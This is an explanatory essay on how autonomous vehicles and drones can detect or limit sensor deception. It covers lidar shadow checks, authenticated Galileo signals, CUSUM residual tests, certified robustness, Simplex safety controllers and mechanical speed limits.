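Remote staff may miss a deception because they depend on what the car's software sends them. The car itself has more data, because its sensors produce raw measurements many times a second. Its software can test whether those measurements are physically possible and consistent with one another. If a deception passes these tests, other parts of the design can still limit the damage the car does.

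### Checking a scene against physics

A solid object blocks laser light, so a lidar gets no echoes from the space behind it. Engineers call this empty region the object's shadow. If the object is lower than the lidar, the length of its shadow on level ground is:

*s* = *hd* / (*H* − *h*)

Here *h* is the object's height, *d* its distance and *H* the height of the lidar. With the lidar at 1.9 m, a car 1.5 m tall and 20 m away casts a shadow 75 m long, while a box 0.5 m tall at the same distance casts a shadow about 7 m long. A forged cluster of points usually lacks a proper shadow, because other laser pulses still pass through the empty air and return from the road behind it.

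*Shadow-Catcher* (2020) predicts where each detected object's shadow should be by tracing lines from the lidar past the object's edges, then checks for points inside that region. An attacker could place false points in a real car's shadow so that the software rejects the car as fake. A second classifier is meant to detect this attack. The system identified abnormal shadows with an average accuracy of more than 94% and held up well against attacks on the check itself. That accuracy is good for a research detector but poor for a car in traffic. If the system misjudged 6% of real objects, it would wrongly flag 18 an hour as fake in a car that passes 300 an hour.

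*Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) uses the same idea in reverse, since a shadow with no detected object in front of it suggests that the software has missed something. This probably helps less against the roadside laser that Sato and colleagues built, because flooding the lidar fills the scan with random points, including where shadows should be. The flooding is easy to notice, but noticing it doesn't reveal where the pedestrian is. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) notes that the protections built into modern lidars are not sufficient against such attacks and proposes recovering the scene from the full waveform of the returning light.

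Software can also compare each scan with earlier ones. If a van that was 40 m ahead a moment ago vanishes from the scans, the software can assume it is still there and slow the car down. This check catches sudden changes but misses an object that the attacker hid before it came into range.

*AD²* includes a detector for camera images disturbed by sound or electromagnetic interference. The simulated attackers did not know about the detector, so it would probably perform worse against attackers who did.

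Another check is to compare sensors of different types. If the lidar detects a van and the camera shows an empty road, one of them is wrong. Duplicate sensors don't help against an attack designed for their type, as *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of perception attacks and listed the absence of defenses based on consistency between sensors among the main gaps.

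An attacker may also be able to make the sensors agree on something false. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) simulated this by adding a false object to camera images and a matching cluster of points to the lidar data. The experiment used no projector or laser, so it tests the software that combines the sensor data, but not whether anyone could aim two devices accurately enough at a moving car.

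### Authenticated satellite signals

Cryptography can confirm that navigation data came from a real satellite. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has offered this to the public since 24 July 2025 through Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Each satellite broadcasts its orbit and clock data, which a receiver needs to calculate its own position. OSNMA adds an authentication code made with a secret key, which the satellites broadcast about half a minute later. The receiver checks that the key belongs to a chain it already trusts, then uses it to recalculate the code and compares the result with the code it received. Because a forger could also use the key once it is released, the receiver accepts only data that arrived before then.

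The receiver therefore must get the time from another source. To start up, it needs a trusted clock accurate to within five minutes, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication adds another layer of protection*. A vehicle that sets its clock only by satellite would be relying on the signal it is trying to check. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) proposes three attacks that exploit this dependence on the clock.

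OSNMA authenticates the data in a signal but not the signal's arrival time, from which the receiver calculates its distance to the satellite. An attacker can therefore still shift the calculated position by recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them with slightly different delays, although OSNMA makes this harder by making the signals less predictable. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) lists two future public services that will also authenticate distances, but not in real time. The document also restricts OSNMA to uses that cannot affect human safety, unless certified or otherwise approved systems complement it.

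Use of OSNMA is nevertheless spreading. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reports that since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU must have a smart tachograph with OSNMA. A tachograph records driving times and does not control the vehicle. For a robotaxi or drone, OSNMA is a useful extra check that rules out the simplest forgeries, but it does not protect against jamming.

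### Adding up small errors

Many attacks avoid sudden changes that a single check would catch. Control engineers look for them by comparing each reading with a prediction. The difference is called the residual, *r*. One common method, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), adds up the residuals over time:

*S*(*k*) = max(0, *S*(*k* − 1) + |*r*(*k*)| − *b*)

*S* starts at zero. At each step *k*, the software adds the size of the new residual and subtracts a fixed allowance *b* for ordinary noise. The maximum keeps *S* from falling below zero, so an attacker can't use a long quiet period to offset later residuals. The software raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *τ*.

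Suppose a delivery drone predicts its position each second from its last satellite reading and its measured movement. The allowance *b* is 0.5 m, the threshold *τ* is 2 m, and an attack starts in the fourth second:

| Second | Residual | Residual minus *b* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 m | −0.3 m | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 m | −0.1 m | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 m | −0.2 m | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 m | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |
| 5 | 1.1 m | 0.6 m | 1.0 m |
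| 6 | 0.8 m | 0.3 m | 1.3 m |
| 7 | 1.3 m | 0.8 m | 2.1 m (alarm) |

CUSUM detects this attack after the false signal has shifted the position by 4.1 m. A simpler test that flags any single residual above 1.5 m would have missed it.

A patient attacker can do much better by keeping every residual just below 0.5 m, so that *S* never rises and no alarm sounds. The accepted errors accumulate, as they do in the position filters described earlier, and reach almost 30 m in a minute. An attacker who also uses up the threshold can shift the position by at most *τ* + *nb* in *n* seconds, or 32 m in a minute. With the simpler test, the limit would be 1.5 m every second, or 90 m in a minute. Lowering *b* to 0.2 m would reduce the CUSUM limit to 14 m, but the ordinary residuals in the second and third seconds would then also add up, and false alarms would become more common.

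A detection rate is meaningless against an attacker who can always avoid detection, because it is always zero. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) assumed that the attacker knows the model, the test and the threshold. They proposed measuring how far this attacker can push the system in a given time without being detected, and comparing this with the average time between false alarms. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) also judges detectors by the harm that hidden attacks can do.

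Urbina and colleagues tested their measure on a room-sized water treatment plant. In one experiment, the attacker made a tank's level sensor report that the water was rising more slowly than it was, so that the tank would overflow before the controller closed the inlet. A test of single readings could prevent a spill only with a threshold so low that it caused many false alarms. CUSUM prevented it with one false alarm about every 170 minutes. Better predictions also helped. When the attacker targeted the water's acidity, the most detailed model delayed dangerous levels for more than five minutes, compared with less than three for two simpler models. None could prevent them indefinitely.

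*Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a test that checks whether readings keep falling on the same side of the prediction. Ordinary errors put readings on both sides, but the patient attacker's errors all push the same way. If each side is equally likely, 20 readings in a row will fall on the same side only about once in 500,000 tries. To avoid detection, the attacker has to mix in errors in the opposite direction, which slows the drift. Satellite errors are less evenly spread, since a tall building can push several readings in a row to the same side, so the test would need a looser limit in a city.

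### What a fleet can do with an alarm

Suppose a detector raises one false alarm per 10,000 vehicle-hours. One vehicle running 20 hours a day would have a false alarm about every 500 days, but a fleet of 1,000 such vehicles would have two a day.

Few published detectors come close to a limit of one false alarm in 10,000 hours. A detector that checks ten lidar scans a second makes 360 million checks in that time. If it wrongly flags one scan in 1,000, each car gets a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Requiring several flagged scans in a row helps, but less than it might seem, because an odd reflection often lasts for several scans.

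The false-alarm rate determines how drastic the response can be:

| False alarms per 10,000 vehicle-hours | In a fleet of 1,000 | A response the fleet could tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | One every 50 days | Stop in the lane |
| 1 | 2 a day | Slow down, park at the next good place and have a person check the pictures |
| 100 | 200 a day | Slow down and give the suspect sensor less weight for a while |
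| 3,500 | 7,000 a day | Record the event for later analysis |

The last row shows the water tank's rate of one false alarm every 170 minutes. That may be tolerable for operators who watch one plant, but it would overwhelm a fleet's staff. At two false alarms a day, a person can look at every case, but if a vehicle stopped in its lane each time, the fleet would make 730 unnecessary stops a year. If the fleet suffers one real attack a year, only one alarm in 731 is genuine, and staff may stop taking alarms seriously.

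An attacker who fails to deceive a car may still trigger its detector, and if the car then stops in a fast lane, the detector has made the attack worse. Urbina and colleagues call the response to alarms one of the biggest open problems and argue that a response to a false alarm must never make the system unsafe. In earlier work, some of them had a controller use its own predictions in place of sensor readings after an alarm. A robotaxi could similarly stop using its satellite receiver for a while and rely on its lidar, map and wheel sensors, which would do little harm if the alarm was false.

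### Making the network harder to deceive

Engineers can also strengthen the neural network itself through adversarial training, in which they generate deceptive images and train the network to interpret them correctly. This usually makes similar attacks less effective but does not guarantee protection against new ones.

Certified robustness does provide a guarantee. For a particular picture, it proves that no change below a certain size can alter the network's answer. One popular method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the picture and takes the most common answer. If the noise has a standard deviation *σ* and the network gives that answer with probability *p*, the answer cannot change as long as the total change to the picture is smaller than:

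*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. With *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is about 0.58. Turning 100 pixels from black to white changes three color values per pixel by 1 each, for a total change of about 17. The certificate therefore covers faint noise across the picture but not a sticker on a stop sign. Other certificates cover patches, but only up to a stated size.

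A certificate does not prove that the network's original answer was right. If the network overlooks a pedestrian in an unaltered picture, the method may certify that mistake. A certificate for a camera network also does not cover false laser echoes. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* adds that adversarial training and certified defenses often require a lot of computing and work only against specific kinds of attack, which makes them less practical for real-time driving.

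### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

Engineers can't completely verify a large neural network for driving, but they can limit what it is able to do. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple one that engineers can analyze fully. A monitor lets the capable controller operate while the system stays within safe conditions and switches to the simple one when the system approaches the limits of those conditions.

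*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied this to finding obstacles. Baidu's Apollo software drove the car, while a separate safety layer used lidar and geometry to distinguish obstacles from the ground. The safety layer doesn't need to classify an obstacle. If it detects something in the car's path that Apollo has missed, it applies the brakes.

Because the method is simple, the researchers could calculate the range *R* within which it must detect an obstacle of a given height. After subtracting a small safety margin, they get the available stopping distance *D*. With a braking rate *a* and a delay *L*, the car can always stop in time if its speed stays below:

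*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

For the back of a sedan, the speed limit was 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), assuming braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds. This implies a stopping distance of about 21 m. The delay is optimistic, since processing a large scan alone takes about 0.04 seconds on an embedded computer. With a total delay of 0.3 seconds, the limit falls to about 56 km/h. The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away from the car.

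The researchers tested the geometric method on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo. An automatic comparison confirmed that the method had detected 7,402 of the 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk. The researchers checked the other 163 by hand and concluded that the method had missed none of them. They attributed 153 cases to inaccurate labels, and in the other ten, the method had split one vehicle into two. They then deleted obstacles from Apollo's output in a simulator. Below the speed limit, the safety layer avoided as many collisions as a car that had braked from the start.

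However, they tested faults, not attacks, and the safety layer relies on lidar alone. If an attacker hides a broken-down van by flooding the lidar, both Apollo and the safety layer may miss it. If an attacker creates a false van, the verified safety layer may brake even when the camera correctly shows an empty road, and the driving software could not prevent this dangerous stop.

Full stops are also a crude response. In *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), the safety layer first reports which limit the driving software's plan violates and requests a new plan. It takes over only if the new plan also fails. The safety layer may also use some of the driving software's results, such as the positions of lane markings, although safety standards normally forbid this. *Synergistic Simplex* proves that the original guarantee still holds under certain conditions, including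 that lane detection and obstacle detection are independent. It counts them as independent because neither uses the other's output, even though both use the same sensors. That is reasonable for software faults but not for an attack on a shared sensor, which can corrupt both at once.

*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that separating the two controllers does not alone make them independent. A safety case also has to examine shared sensors, power supplies, processors and communication. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a design that runs the AI software and the safety monitor in separate compartments on one computer, and reports successful tests on a small rover with a camera and lidar. The compartments make it harder for an intruder in the AI software to disable the monitor, but they don't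 protect the monitor from false measurements.

Safety envelopes on distance have the same weakness. In 2017, researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, published a formula for the smallest safe gap to the car ahead:

*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)² / 2*b*₁ − *v*₂² / 2*b*₂

The car behind travels at *v*₁, may accelerate at *a* during its response time *ρ*, and then brakes at *b*₁ or harder. The car ahead travels at *v*₂ and brakes at *b*₂ at most. If both drive at 60 km/h, with *ρ* = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b*₁ = 6 m/s² and *b*₂ = 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 17 m. The mathematics is sound, but the software relies on a sensor to measure the actual gap. If an attacker makes the car ahead appear 10 m farther away than it is, the software will accept a real gap of 7 m.

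### Refusing a dangerous order

On-board limits can also protect a vehicle from its own back end. Several companies told Senator Markey in letters that their vehicles refuse dangerous advice. Interiano wrote that Aurora's trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. May Mobility wrote that its software can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion, and Waymo says it tests this kind of refusal in every software release.

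Most of these refusals depend on perception. Motional's letter gives the example of a car that won't proceed when it detects an object in its planned path. If a laser has hidden the object, that check won't stop the car. The school-bus incident in Austin showed a related limit when the car followed a wrong answer to a question about the bus's signals.

Tesla's limits on remote driving depend much less on what the car perceives. According to Tesla's letter, the car accepts direct control only from a standstill, after checking the connection quality and its own condition, and it restricts speed and acceleration. It can measure its speed with wheel sensors, which would be hard to spoof from the roadside. An intruder with a stolen login could still drive the car into something, but only at 10 mph or less.

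A strict rule that a car must refuse remote commands that conflict with its sensors can make a false obstacle more effective. For example, an attacker might use a laser to make a robotaxi's lidar detect a wall that isn't there. A remote assistant sees an empty road on camera and tells the car to proceed, but the car refuses because its lidar still detects the wall. One compromise is to let the car creep forward at walking pace when the assistant's judgment and the camera image both contradict the lidar. If the assistant is wrong or is an impostor, the car can still stop within a fraction of a meter once another sensor or a contact switch in the bumper detects something.

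### Depending less on perception

Designers have three main ways to limit the harm from a successful deception:

| Measure | What it has to sense | If an attacker hides a van from the lidar | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate radar with its own braking controller | Radio echoes | Can brake, unless the attacker also deceives the radar | Adds its own false stops |
| Lower speed when the view is uncertain | How far different sensors confirm a clear road | Reduces the impact or prevents it | Slower trips |
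| Mechanical limit on speed | Nothing | Always limits the impact | Rules out fast roads |

A separate channel is not fully independent if it shares any part with the main system. A radar may detect the van, but its readings may pass through the same fusion software before they reach the brakes, and that software can still discard them. To benefit fully, the designer has to give the radar a direct path to the brakes and accept that the car will sometimes stop for a metal sign or bridge.

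Lower speed helps against almost any deception. In the earlier example, the laser hid the van until the robotaxi, traveling at 60 km/h, was 10 m away, and the car hit it at about 52 km/h. At 40 km/h, with the same brakes and reaction time, the impact speed would be about 20 km/h. At 30 km/h, the car would stop with more than 2 m to spare.

Knowing when to slow down is difficult because the software may still report high confidence after a successful deception. The operator could therefore limit the car to a speed at which it can stop within the distance that two different types of sensor both report as clear. With braking at 7 m/s² and a delay of 0.3 seconds, a clear distance of 40 m would allow about 78 km/h, and 15 m would allow 45 km/h. The laser alone could no longer make the car drive fast toward the van, because the camera would also have to miss the van. But the car would also slow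 down in fog, in heavy rain and when its lenses are dirty, and an attacker could slow it by blinding one sensor.

Mechanical limits don't depend on measurements that an attacker could falsify. Pressure vessels in chemical plants often have a relief valve that the pressure itself pushes open, so the valve works even if every sensor and computer is wrong. A road vehicle has no close equivalent, because an approaching collision produces no force that could apply the brakes before contact.

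Designers can still limit a machine's energy through its weight and gearing. A 50 kg delivery robot geared for at most 6 km/h has about 70 joules of kinetic energy at top speed, while a 2,000 kg car at 60 km/h has 4,000 times as much. No forged order, malicious update or false echo can make the motor drive the robot past its mechanical top speed on level ground, so mechanical limits are a strong protection for sidewalk and warehouse robots. A robotaxi or truck that must keep up with highway traffic can't use such a low limit, so it must rely on separate sensors and cautious speeds.
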